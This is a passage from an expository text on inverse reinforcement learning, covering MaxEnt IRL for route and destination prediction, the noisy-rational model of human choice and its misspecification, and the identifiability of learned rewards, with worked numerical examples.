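The 22 features do not include the time of day or the traffic. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose between familiar routes under six conditions, such as rush hour and fresh snow. For the pair of places the students knew best, only six chose the same route under every condition. That paper's version of the model therefore has separate weights for different times of day and days of the week, and features for accidents, congestion and closures.

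They tested this version on 55,725 decisions at junctions, with the destination known. It predicted 93.2% of the turns correctly, and 91.0% without the information about time and traffic. The best model that only counted past turns at each junction reached 86.2%. Such a model has little data for junctions with few recorded trips.

### Predicting the destination

A navigation device often doesn't know where the driver is going. Because MaxEnt IRL gives probabilities to whole routes, a learner can infer the destination from the first part of a trip with Bayes' theorem, which turns the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis into the probability of each hypothesis. If the driver has gone from A to B, the result is

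P(destination | trip so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B → destination) / Z(A → destination)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(destination) is how probable the destination was before the trip began, and each Z sums the exponentiated rewards of all routes between the two places. The reward already collected between A and B is the same for every destination, so it cancels.

The ratio is high if the driver's progress has made the destination easier to reach. Suppose one destination is four miles west of the driver and another is four miles east, with a single road between them and a reward of −1 per mile. After the driver goes one mile west, the ratio is exp(−3) / exp(−4), or 2.72, for the western destination and exp(−5) / exp(−4), or 0.37, for the eastern one. If both were equally probable at first, the western destination now has a probability of 88%.

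Ziebart and colleagues first tried this with five destinations around Pittsburgh. In their example, when a driver starts out heading west, the three eastern destinations become improbable. The model then divides its probability between the other two, mainly according to how often drivers go to each.

The larger test in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* used 1,881 trips and did not restrict the destinations to a short list. Ziebart and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and true destinations. They compared their method with Predestination, a system by Krumm and Horvitz that divides the map into cells and assumes that drivers approach their destination efficiently, and with a Markov model based on counts of past turns. The table gives the average error in kilometres for the best variant of each method at each point in the trip.

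| Share of trip seen | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt IRL | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.13 |
| Predestination | 7.74 | 7.26 | 5.17 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
| Markov model | 9.31 | 8.50 | 7.91 | 7.58 | 6.94 | 6.40 |

MaxEnt IRL is clearly more accurate than Predestination early in the trip, when a prediction is most useful, and about as accurate from the middle onwards. An error of 6.7 kilometres is still large for a trip within one city. Taxi drivers are hard to predict because they visit many more places than most people.

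### Neural networks as reward functions

The gradient has the same structure for any reward that adds up along a trajectory. If r(s) is the reward of state s and θ stands for whatever numbers determine it, the gradient is

∇L(θ) = Σ (demonstrated visits to s − expected visits to s) × ∇r(s)

with the sum over all states. The first factor requires the forward and backward passes, and the second depends only on the form of the reward. Researchers can therefore change either part without the other. Most later versions of the method do one or both, while keeping the assumption that a person's choices become exponentially more probable as their reward rises.

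*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the reward's weighted sum of features with a neural network, a function built from layers of simple operations whose weights are adjusted during training. At each training step, the network assigns a reward to every state, and the learner computes the expected visits to each state under those rewards. The learner then adjusts the weights using the difference between the demonstrated and expected visits, along with backpropagation, the standard method for finding how each weight affects the network's output. If the network consists only of a linear output layer, this is the same as the 2008 method.

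The network can represent preferences that a linear reward with the same features cannot. For example, a driver may accept tolls on fast roads but not on slow ones. The network can learn this from the demonstrations, but a linear reward can express it only if the designer adds a feature for the combination of toll and speed. The network still assigns a reward to each road separately, so it cannot make a second toll mile worse than the first if their features are identical.

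Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on artificial grids, where they knew the true reward. In one grid, every cell was red or blue. A cell had a positive reward if exactly four of the nine cells in and around it were blue, a negative reward if exactly five were, and no reward otherwise. A linear reward cannot express this, because each additional blue cell would have to change the reward in the same direction. The network recovered the pattern with high accuracy, while linear MaxEnt IRL failed and a method using Gaussian processes, a statistical tool for fitting smooth functions, needed more demonstrations. On an older benchmark with a simpler reward, the Gaussian-process method did well with few demonstrations, and the network needed more to match it.

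These tests show what the network can represent, but not how well it describes people, because the demonstrations came from a program that chose 30% of its actions at random and the rest optimally. With a network, the search is also no longer guaranteed to have only one peak, and the weights no longer have a simple meaning such as seconds per mile.

### Sampling instead of exact sums

The forward and backward passes need a list of states and known transition probabilities. A robot arm's joints can take any angle, so its states can't be listed, and its designer may not know exactly how objects will respond. The learner can instead estimate Z from a sample of trajectories.

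The basic technique for estimating Z is importance sampling. The learner draws trajectories from a distribution q that it can sample from, and averages exp(θ · f(τ)) / q(τ) over them. Dividing by q(τ) corrects for the fact that q produces some trajectories more often than others. For the driver, suppose q gives each route a probability of one third, and ten draws produce A four times and B and C three times each. The estimate of Z is 3 × (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.434 + 3 × 0.189) / 10, or 1.76. The true value is 1.62, and more draws would bring the estimate closer.

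The estimate is poor if q seldom produces the trajectories that contribute most to Z. If q is the model's own distribution P, a single draw gives Z exactly, because exp(θ · f(τ)) divided by P(τ) is always Z. This is a reason to improve q along with the reward, so that q produces more of the trajectories that the current reward makes probable.

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) lists guided cost learning and adversarial IRL among the extensions that applied neural networks to such problems. Guided cost learning, by Finn, Levine and Abbeel, is a sampling method. Adversarial methods train two networks against each other, one that produces behaviour and one that learns to distinguish that behaviour from the demonstrations. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, discussed below, notes that this training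 can be unstable.

Sampling can also introduce bias. Snoswell and colleagues derived a sampling method for the 2008 formula that doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities. They warn that it may favour short demonstrations, which receive larger weights in the estimate.

### Route-finding in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the same task as the Pittsburgh study, this time on a map of 200 million states. The Google researchers believed theirs was the largest published study of IRL in a real setting. The features include predicted travel time, distance, road surface, speed limit and road type, and the demonstrations are trips that people made with navigation switched on.

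On a map of this size, even the forward and backward passes are too slow, so the researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. They also gave the backward pass a better starting point. The original method starts with information only at the destination, which spreads across the map one road at a time. Their version, MaxEnt++, starts with the reward of the best route from every place to the destination, which a standard route-finding algorithm computes quickly.

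A third change, called receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), alters the probabilities themselves. It computes random choices only for the first H steps away from the demonstrated route and assumes the best route from there on. With no limit on H it is the same as MaxEnt++, with H = 1 it is the action-based model, and with H = 0 it is maximum margin planning. The three methods from the Pittsburgh study thus correspond to different values of H, and a lower H needs less computation.

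The researchers compared the methods in a set of metropolitan areas. The table gives the percentage of car trips whose exact route each method predicted. In a sparse linear reward, most of the weights are zero.

| Form of the reward | Maximum margin | Action-based | MaxEnt IRL | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 42.4 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| Sparse linear | 48.5 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
| Neural network | 42.4 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
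| Network and sparse linear | 46.8 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.3 |

MaxEnt IRL's advantage over the action-based model has almost disappeared here, and with a neural network alone the action-based model does better. The form of the reward matters much more than the choice of method. Replacing the linear reward with the combined one improves MaxEnt IRL's result by about five percentage points, while switching among the three probabilistic methods changes the result by less than one.

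MaxEnt IRL predicted more routes exactly with a sparse linear reward than with a neural network, but its log loss was 26.7 with the linear reward and 3.7 with the network. With the linear reward, it must therefore have given extremely low probabilities to some routes that people took. Accuracy doesn't measure how low those probabilities were. The combined reward had the highest accuracy and the lowest loss, at 2.9.

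In the worldwide test, RHIP with the combined reward predicted 49.6% of car routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for a hand-designed rule based on travel time and penalties. The researchers report relative gains of 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers, and say they applied the resulting policy in Google Maps.

Google can compute and store the reward of every road in advance, then run a fast search for the route with the highest total when someone asks for directions. The probabilities, which come from modeling a person who chooses with some randomness, are used only to learn the reward from imperfect trips.

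### Goals and groups of people

In robotics, according to Wantlin and colleagues, developers usually train a machine to copy demonstrations directly or to maximise a reward a person has written. Gammelli and colleagues explain that the main weakness of copying is that a small error takes the robot to a situation the expert never met, where it is likely to make a larger one. Their textbook presents IRL as the main alternative.

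Wantlin and colleagues want a machine to imitate a person after a single demonstration, with no further training. One demonstration is too little to fit many reward weights, so they assume that the person is trying to reach a goal state and infer only that goal. This generalises the Pittsburgh destination problem. Their machine practises reaching goals that it sets for itself, and a second network learns to infer the goal from a trajectory.

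The partition function Z matters because it differs between goals. Suppose a demonstration earns a reward of 3 under either of two goals, and ln Z is 5 for the first and 3.5 for the second. The demonstration then has a probability of 14% under the first goal and 61% under the second. If the goals were equally likely beforehand, the second now has a probability of 82%, whereas a learner that left out Z would still give each goal 50%.

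Wantlin and colleagues prove that one earlier method for imitation from a single demonstration makes this mistake and can misidentify what the demonstrator is doing. Because Z is hard to compute in large problems, they train the second network to approximate the goal probabilities directly. They report that their method outperformed earlier ones on simulated control tasks, including some without a single goal state.

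The Pittsburgh study treated 25 drivers as if they shared one set of weights. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) fits separate weights for different groups without knowing who belongs to which. The method estimates the probability that each demonstration came from each group. It then adjusts each group's weights with the usual gradient, counting every demonstration in proportion to that probability, and repeats both steps.

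The method also marks an unvisited state as forbidden if removing it from the map makes the demonstrations sufficiently more probable. Removing a state eliminates the trajectories that pass through it, which lowers Z and makes the remaining trajectories more probable.

Shah and colleagues tried this on a grid of 36 squares with 20 demonstrations, half from an agent that preferred grass and half from one that preferred rocks. The method identified the water squares that both agents had to avoid, but it also marked several ordinary squares as forbidden because neither agent had crossed them. Both agents were programs that sampled their paths from the maximum-entropy distribution, so the test could not show how well the method works for people who choose differently.

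## The model of a person that the fit assumes

Once the learner treats θ · f(τ) as what the driver wants, the formula

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z

becomes a claim about the driver. Researchers call this claim the noisy-rational model, or the Boltzmann-rational model, after a distribution of the same form in physics. For the driver with three routes, it has five parts:

- The driver has one reward, which stays the same on all ten trips.
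- The driver knows how the world works, including where each road leads and how many toll miles it has.
- Every route counted in Z was available to the driver.
- The driver's departures from the best route are random, and they are rarer the more they cost. A route with a reward 5 lower than the best one would be 0.007 times as likely.
- The driver is only trying to reach the destination, and would choose in the same way if nobody were recording the trips.

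A mismatch between such a model and a person's real behaviour is called misspecification. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) expect some mismatch in every application, except possibly in narrow domains. They cite Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models.

### The rationality parameter

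Many versions of the formula include a rationality parameter, β:

P(τ) = exp(β θ · f(τ)) / Z

If β is zero, the driver takes each of the three routes a third of the time, whatever the weight on tolls. As β grows, the driver takes the best route more often.

β and θ appear in the formula only as a product. The ten trips fix this product at −0.834, which could mean a β of 1 and a θ of −0.834, or a β of 10 and a θ of −0.083, or a β of 0.1 and a θ of −8.34. A careful driver who barely minds tolls therefore produces the same trips as a careless driver who hates them. MaxEnt IRL in its original form sets β to one, so the weight it returns is really the product.

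For many purposes this does no harm. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking of routes unchanged, so a planner recommends the same route. The ratios between weights also stay the same. If a minute of driving has a weight of −0.2 and a toll mile has a weight of −0.84, a toll mile is as bad as 4.2 minutes for any value of β. The scale matters when the learner has to compare one person's reward with another's. If two people share a car and disagree about the toll road, their fitted weights do not show which of them minds it more.

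Further assumptions can partly separate the two numbers. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes a model in which β varies with the situation, because people are more skilled at some parts of a task than at others. Lerner notes that this model cannot separate the reward parameters from the skill parameters with data from one person, so it needs several people who share the same reward. Suppose a second driver dislikes tolls as much as the first but averages 0.8 toll miles. The fitted product for the second driver is −0.305, so the first driver's β must be 2.7 times the second's. We can still infer only this ratio from the trips, not either driver's β.

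### Where the model comes from

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the model to the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Under Luce's rule, each option has a positive desirability v, and a person chooses it with probability

P(option) = v(option) / (sum of v over all options)

The noisy-rational model is the special case in which v is the exponential of the reward. Under the rule, the ratio between two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is available. If route C closes, the driver should still take B 0.434 times as often as A, so 70% of trips would be on A and 30% on B.

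The same formula also follows from an idea of Herbert Simon's. Simon proposed that people satisfice, which means that they settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. We can describe such a person by the average amount ε by which their reward falls short of the best available:

Σ p(τ) R(τ) = R(best) − ε

Many distributions satisfy this condition. If we choose the one with the highest entropy, Lagrange multipliers again give an exponential form, with p(τ) proportional to exp(β R(τ)), where β is the multiplier on the condition. Each value of ε gives exactly one value of β.

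If the driver's reward is −1 per toll mile, route A is the best, with a reward of 0. A driver whose average reward falls short of that by 0.1 has a β of 2.38, and one who falls short by 0.5, as in the record, has a β of 0.834. A driver who chooses at random falls short by 1 and has a β of 0. If the shortfall is greater than 1, β is negative, and the driver takes worse routes more often than better ones.

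The derivation gives β a meaning, but the exponential form again comes from the entropy principle, so it is not evidence that people who satisfice choose this way. For example, a driver who alternates between A and B because both are good enough also falls short by 0.5, but never takes C.

### How the list of options changes the result

The value of 0.834 also depends on which routes are on the list. If the map lists the toll-free route A as two variants, the same ten trips give the matching condition

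(x + 2x²) / (2 + x + x²) = 0.5

Its positive solution is x = 2/3, which gives the weight of −0.405 mentioned earlier. The driver appears to mind tolls about half as much, although the driver has not changed.

This happens because a weight of zero means the driver picks a route from the list at random, and the fitted weight measures how far the driver departs from that. Each additional copy of route A lowers the average toll mileage of a random pick, so a weaker dislike of tolls explains the same trips.

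| Copies of route A on the list | Toll miles if the choice were random | Fitted θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.834 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.405 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.166 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.43 | +0.127 |

With five copies, the weight changes sign and the driver appears to like tolls. Copies of the other routes can also distort the weight. Listing C twice and the others once gives a weight of −1.099.

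Debreu raised this problem with Luce's rule in 1960. The rule was meant for clearly different options, but Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot arm or a car can follow a continuous range of trajectories, many of them nearly the same.

Bobu and colleagues tested whether people respond to near-copies as the model predicts. They recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed an attention check, and asked the rest to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group chose between two equally short paths, one on each side, and 47.5% went left. The other group, of 37 people, had two more paths on the right, similar to the original right-hand path. The noisy-rational model predicts from the first group's choices that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did.

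Their alternative model, LESS, divides the exponentiated reward of each trajectory by how much the trajectory resembles all the available ones:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / (total similarity of τ to all trajectories)

In the simplest version, only trajectories with identical features count as similar, and they share the probability of a single option. The two variants of A both have zero toll miles, so they count as one option, and the weight returns exactly to −0.834. In the full version, similarity declines gradually as the features differ more. If similarity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a toll mile, adding the second copy of A changes the weight only from −0.805 to −0.743.

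For the second group, LESS predicted that 47.5% would go left. The observed 41% was not statistically significantly different from that prediction, but it was from the noisy-rational prediction of 23%. With 37 people and one artificial grid, this is modest evidence for LESS and stronger evidence against the noisy-rational prediction.

LESS also depends on the designer's choice of features. If toll mileage is the only feature, two toll-free roads on opposite sides of the city count as the same option. In simulations comparing LESS with the noisy-rational model, the model that the artificial demonstrators followed recovered rewards better.

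Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The true rewards were unknown, so they measured how much the inferred reward changed when they estimated Z from different samples of trajectories. With one demonstration and a small sample, LESS was more consistent than the noisy-rational model in two of the three tasks. When they pooled everyone's demonstrations, LESS was less consistent.

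### False beliefs and missing information

A person who misunderstands how something works makes mistakes in a consistent direction. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studied this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Because the game sets the goal, the researchers knew the reward and could fit the players' beliefs about the game's physics instead. They used the soft Bellman equations to find the physics under which the players' actions were most probable. The best fit was a game that ran more slowly than the real one. The players acted as if gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed.

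The researchers tested the fitted beliefs by building an assistant that inferred where a player was trying to go and took the action that led there in the real game. With its help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

Reddy and colleagues tested separately how false beliefs affect an inferred reward, using a simulated agent that had false beliefs about how its actions moved it around a grid. The causal version of MaxEnt IRL failed to learn the agent's reward when it assumed that the agent knew the true dynamics, but learned it accurately when given the fitted beliefs. They also mention another possible explanation for the players' behaviour: people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one requires too much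 calculation.

A learner can be misled just as badly when it overlooks what the person doesn't know. Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 essay on misspecification in IRL, describe a person who walks to a café and finds it closed. A learner that assumes the person knew this would infer that they wanted a walk rather than a drink. They also describe someone who keeps forgetting and resetting passwords. The learner might infer that this person wants to reset passwords.

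People also change as they gain experience. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulated demonstrators who were still learning to cross a slippery grid. The observing machine had to identify the true reward among 25 possibilities. When it wrongly assumed that the demonstrator's behaviour was fixed, it gave the true reward a probability only slightly above chance (4%), even after 181 demonstrations. The early demonstrations were the most misleading, which is a reason to let people practise before recording them.

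A demonstrator who is still learning can also be more informative than an experienced one if the machine models the learning. A person who tries something and then stops doing it reveals a dislike that settled behaviour might not show. Giles and Chan found that the machine usually inferred the reward well even when its model of the learning process was wrong in some details. Both findings come from simulated demonstrators, so they do not show how well the approach works for people.

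### People who cannot show what they want

The formula compares a demonstration with everything in Z, including things the person cannot do. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of a person using a joystick to make a robot arm carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but the arm is hard to control, and their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee.

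Suppose the possible trajectories spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the cup. The robot starts with two equally likely rewards, both proportional to the amount spilled. One subtracts 5 for a full spilled cup, and the other adds 5. If the robot compares the demonstration with all five trajectories, it gives 92% probability to the reward for spilling. If it compares the demonstration only with the two that spill the most, which are all the person can manage, it gives 78% probability to the reward for keeping the coffee in the cup.

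A robot rarely knows exactly what a person is able to do, so Jonnavittula and Losey examined whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate the person's abilities. For a person who always picks the best trajectory they can manage, they prove that a robot that overestimates those abilities can become certain of the wrong reward. If it underestimates them, at worst it learns nothing. They therefore compare each demonstration only with trajectories the person could probably have produced: slight random variations of the demonstration, versions that need fewer joystick commands, and versions in which the commands change less.

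In a test of this, ten students used a joystick to control a robot arm in three tasks. The robot estimated the reward more accurately and behaved more as the students wanted than it did with Bayesian IRL, a standard method that compares demonstrations with every possible trajectory. MaxEnt IRL was not the method used for comparison, but it also sums over all trajectories, so the same problem should affect it.

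The researchers designed the tasks so that nobody could demonstrate them properly, for example by adding noise to the arm's motion. Their method treats each demonstration as roughly the best the person can do. That would be the wrong explanation for a skilled person who was careless or didn't mind spilling some coffee.

### Procrastination and reflexes

A person who knows the options and can carry them out may still not follow the plan they would endorse. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this with Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She loses 1 unit of reward whenever she does the work, and the reward for finishing falls slightly with each day of delay. Someone who plans consistently would do the task on the first day or not at all. Alice cares about the task but leaves it until the last day.

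They ran IRL on this example with two models of Alice. The first was a noisy-rational model with an unknown amount of noise. After Alice had waited six days, the inferred probability that she did not care about the task was very high. When she did the task, the estimate returned to about where it had started, because noise could now account for the whole sequence. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and rewards. Under this model, the probability that Alice did not care never became high.

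This calculation shows that more observations can make a misspecified model assign higher probability to a wrong answer. Alice has the same reason to wait each day, so her delays do not cancel out over several days as random mistakes would. She is invented, so the calculation does not show how often people behave like her.

Reflexes raise a different problem because they may not be choices. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who instinctively hits back when attacked. A learner that treats the blow as a choice will look for a reward that explains it. Habits can mislead a learner in the same way. If the driver takes route A mainly because it was once the only road, the learner will still attribute those trips to a dislike of tolls.

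### When the learned reward is still usable

Skalse and Abate asked how a person can differ from a model without making the model's conclusions wrong. They assumed unlimited data, so that the learner knows the person's policy exactly, and judged the learned reward by two standards. The weaker standard requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. The table lists the differences between the person and the model that each standard allows.

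| Model the learner assumes | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal choice | None | No guarantee, even if the model is correct |
| Action-based noisy choice | Any policy that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A different β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A different weight on entropy |

The last row is closest to MaxEnt IRL. The weight on entropy is equivalent to 1/β, so a mistake in it only rescales the reward. Any other difference between the person and the model can change the ranking of policies.

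In the earlier three-path example, a driver who chooses turn by turn, as the action-based model assumes, takes path 3 most often, although its reward is 0.5 lower than that of the other two. If we fit MaxEnt IRL to these trips, with a feature that identifies path 3, it gives path 3 a reward 0.19 higher than the others. A planner using this reward would therefore always recommend path 3, the worst of the three.

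Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the standard models tolerates an error in the transition probabilities or the discount factor. Suppose a person is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger one in five steps, and discounts each step by a factor of 0.9. The later reward must then be worth 1.69, but a learner that assumes no discounting will estimate it at 1. Skalse and Abate found this surprising, since researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

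Their standards require the optimal policies or the ranking to be exactly right. They presume that a nearly correct discount factor gives a nearly correct ranking, but they did not analyse this case. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much error in the model of the person affects error in the learned reward. They measured the reward error by the squared distance between the learned and true reward parameters, and the model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one.

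Their first result is that when actions are continuous, a person's policy can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead to a reward error more than half the largest possible one. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner observes one choice. The person follows the assumed model, except that if their reward parameter is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around the observed one. If the interval is narrow enough, this exception barely changes the person's overall behaviour. But it makes the observed number far more probable for a parameter below 0.001 than for any other, and a learner that doesn't know about the exception can infer a very different value.

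Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the recorded data. They rule it out in their second result by assuming that, for both the person and the model, the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the person's policy and the model's, so a better model of the person gives a tighter limit on the error.

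For the driver's three routes, the curvature is the variance of the toll mileage. It shrinks towards zero as the weight becomes extreme, because a driver who already avoids tolls on almost every trip hardly changes behaviour when the weight doubles. If we restrict the weight to between −2 and 2, c is 0.159. A divergence of 0.01 then limits the typical error in the weight to about 0.35, if the driver's real behaviour also meets the condition. This limit is useful but not tight for a weight of −0.834.

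The limits for particular biases can be much looser. Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor is at most proportional to the error in that factor. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and a person who discounts by 0.90 when the learner assumes 0.95, their formula gives a limit of 80, which is large enough to allow almost any behaviour. The divergence must therefore disappear as the bias does, but a moderate bias could still do harm.

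Their experiments were more encouraging. On small grids and in Lunar Lander, they simulated players with false beliefs about the dynamics, and the error in the learned reward grew gradually as these beliefs became less accurate. Simulated short-sightedness on the grids had a similar effect. They also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity, and trained a program to imitate their play. They then moved the learner's assumed model in steps from near-optimal play towards the program's behaviour. The error in the reward fell as the model improved, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the reward.

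This supports the second result in one game with one unknown number, the position of the landing pad. The test also favoured that result, because each step moved the model directly towards the behaviour it was meant to describe. A researcher who adds a new bias to a model of real people cannot be sure that it brings the model closer to their behaviour.

Accurate prediction is not a reliable guide either. Steinhardt and Evans consider a person who does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but small errors in its details could bring its score below 99%. Steinhardt and Evans accept as reasonable the objection that the way a person works often reveals the goal, for example when a student concentrates on the topics in an exam. But they warn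 that simple models have sometimes predicted better than models closer to the real mechanism.

The Pittsburgh and Google Maps studies tested their rewards mainly by how well those rewards predicted routes, so the scores are only indirect evidence of what the drivers wanted. A learner could try to infer a driver's beliefs and biases along with the reward, but it would then have to determine more unknowns from the same trips.

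## What demonstrations leave undetermined

Even if the noisy-rational model describes the driver exactly and the learner can record unlimited trips, the learner cannot always determine what the driver wants.

### Tolls or traffic

Suppose every toll mile in the three-route example is also a busy mile, and the toll-free roads are quiet. The reward now has two weights:

R(τ) = θ_toll × (toll miles) + θ_busy × (busy miles)

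The toll and traffic counts are equal on every route, so only the sum of their weights affects the driver's choices. The ten trips fix that sum at −0.834. The same trips fit a driver who dislikes only tolls, one who dislikes only traffic, or one who likes traffic but hates tolls. Features that always vary together are called confounded.

MaxEnt IRL still returns a definite pair of weights. The two features have equal counts, so their weights have the same gradient. If the search starts from zero, the weights move together and stop at −0.417 each. We can't infer anything about the driver from this equal split, because it depends on the designer's choice of units. If the designer had measured busy roads in kilometres, the gradient for that feature would be 1.61 times as large, and traffic would account for 72% of the dislike. The earlier penalty on large weights doesn't determine the split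 either, because it is the same for every split in which neither weight is positive.

The table compares four drivers who behave identically on the old roads. On a new trip, they can take either 2 toll miles without traffic or 2 busy miles without a toll. In the last column, they are back on the old roads, but the city has abolished the toll.

| θ_toll | θ_busy | Takes A on the old roads | Takes the busy road on the new trip | Takes A after the toll ends |
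|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.834 | 0 | 62% | 84% | 33% |
| −0.417 | −0.417 | 62% | 50% | 48% |
| 0 | −0.834 | 62% | 16% | 62% |
| −1.834 | +1 | 62% | 99.7% | 9% |

More trips on the old roads would never distinguish these drivers, because the likelihood of those trips depends only on the sum of the weights. A few trips on the new roads would be enough to tell them apart. If the driver took the busy road on eight of ten new trips, the best-fitting weights would be −0.76 for toll miles and −0.07 for busy miles.

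Whether the ambiguity matters therefore depends on how the learner will use the reward. All four pairs of weights predict trips on the old roads equally well, but their predictions differ when something changes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this to Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. People's decision rules change when a policy changes, so a rule fitted to past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, and a forecaster needs to know the rewards behind the rule.

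Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguish imitating a person from understanding them. A machine that only has to imitate a person can use a false account of their preferences if it leads to the right behaviour. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), many existing studies could ignore the ambiguity because every reward that fitted their data was equally good for their purpose. The ambiguity became a problem when researchers used a learned reward in a new environment.

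Confounding also affects other ways of learning goals. In the video game CoinRun, the player has to collect a coin that is always on the right. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how agents trained on the game can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) examined rewards learned from preferences between behaviours instead of demonstrations. These rewards did well on held-out data, but policies that maximised them often failed at the task, even when the researchers used more data.

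### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Confounding depends on which features the designer lists. A different ambiguity appears if the learner can give every action in every state its own reward. We saw earlier that giving each junction a height, and rewarding the driver for height gained, leaves all choices unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell described this kind of change in 1999, and it is known as potential shaping. It replaces the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ with

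r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, plays the part of the height and γ is the discount factor.

Cao and colleagues worked out which rewards fit a person who follows the causal version of the noisy-rational model. Suppose the learner knows the policy, P(a | s), exactly. For any values V(s) that we assign to the states, there is exactly one reward that produces both this policy and these values. With β equal to one, it is

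r(s, a) = ln P(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

This leaves one free number for each state. Cao and colleagues also explain this by counting. With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state add to one, so the policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, n fewer than the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* credits the result to Cao and colleagues and to Magnac and Thesmar, who published in economics in 2002.

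The toll road with an exit after one mile shows what this freedom allows. Both rewards in the table produce the same behaviour.

| Action | Reward of −0.834 per toll mile | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take the free road | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the toll road | −0.834 | +0.166 |
| Leave at the exit | 0 | −1 |
| Stay on for a second mile | −0.834 | −1.834 |

The alternative reward adds 1 for reaching the exit and subtracts 1 for whatever the driver does next. The totals for routes A, B and C are the same as before, so no number of trips can distinguish the two rewards. However, the alternative describes a driver who enjoys entering the toll road and dislikes everything after that.

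Suppose roadworks now divert the toll road so that it leads directly to the destination after one mile. The driver's true reward is −0.834 for each toll mile, so the driver will enter the toll road on 30% of trips. The alternative reward predicts 54% because it still includes the extra 1 for reaching the exit, although the driver no longer goes there. If the learner had attached the extra 1 to the exit instead of the action, it would no longer apply and the prediction would be correct. The 1999 result holds for every environment because its added reward depends on the next state.

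*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to problems with continuous states and actions. It shows that demonstrations in a fixed environment identify the reward up to potential shaping and changes to the reward for situations that never arise. The toll-or-traffic problem falls under the second exception, because the old trips never include a busy road without a toll.

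### Evidence from more than one environment

A person's choice of action depends on both its immediate reward and the value of where it leads. To separate the two, the learner needs a case in which they combine differently. Cao and colleagues prove that a learner that knows β can typically determine the reward, up to an additive constant, by observing two people who have the same reward but different discount factors, or who have the same reward but act in sufficiently different environments.

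The roadworks are such a case. When the toll road leads directly to the destination, a driver who enters it on 30% of trips must value entering at 0.834 less than taking the free road. This rules out the alternative reward. A second driver could provide the same information without roadworks. If this driver has the same reward but gives half as much weight to anything after the exit, they would enter the toll road on 34% of trips instead of 38%, and we could calculate the value of reaching the exit from that difference.

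A deadline can help in a similar way. Just before it, people choose for immediate reward because they have little future left to consider. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which one can identify a reward that is constant over time from how behaviour changes as a known deadline approaches.

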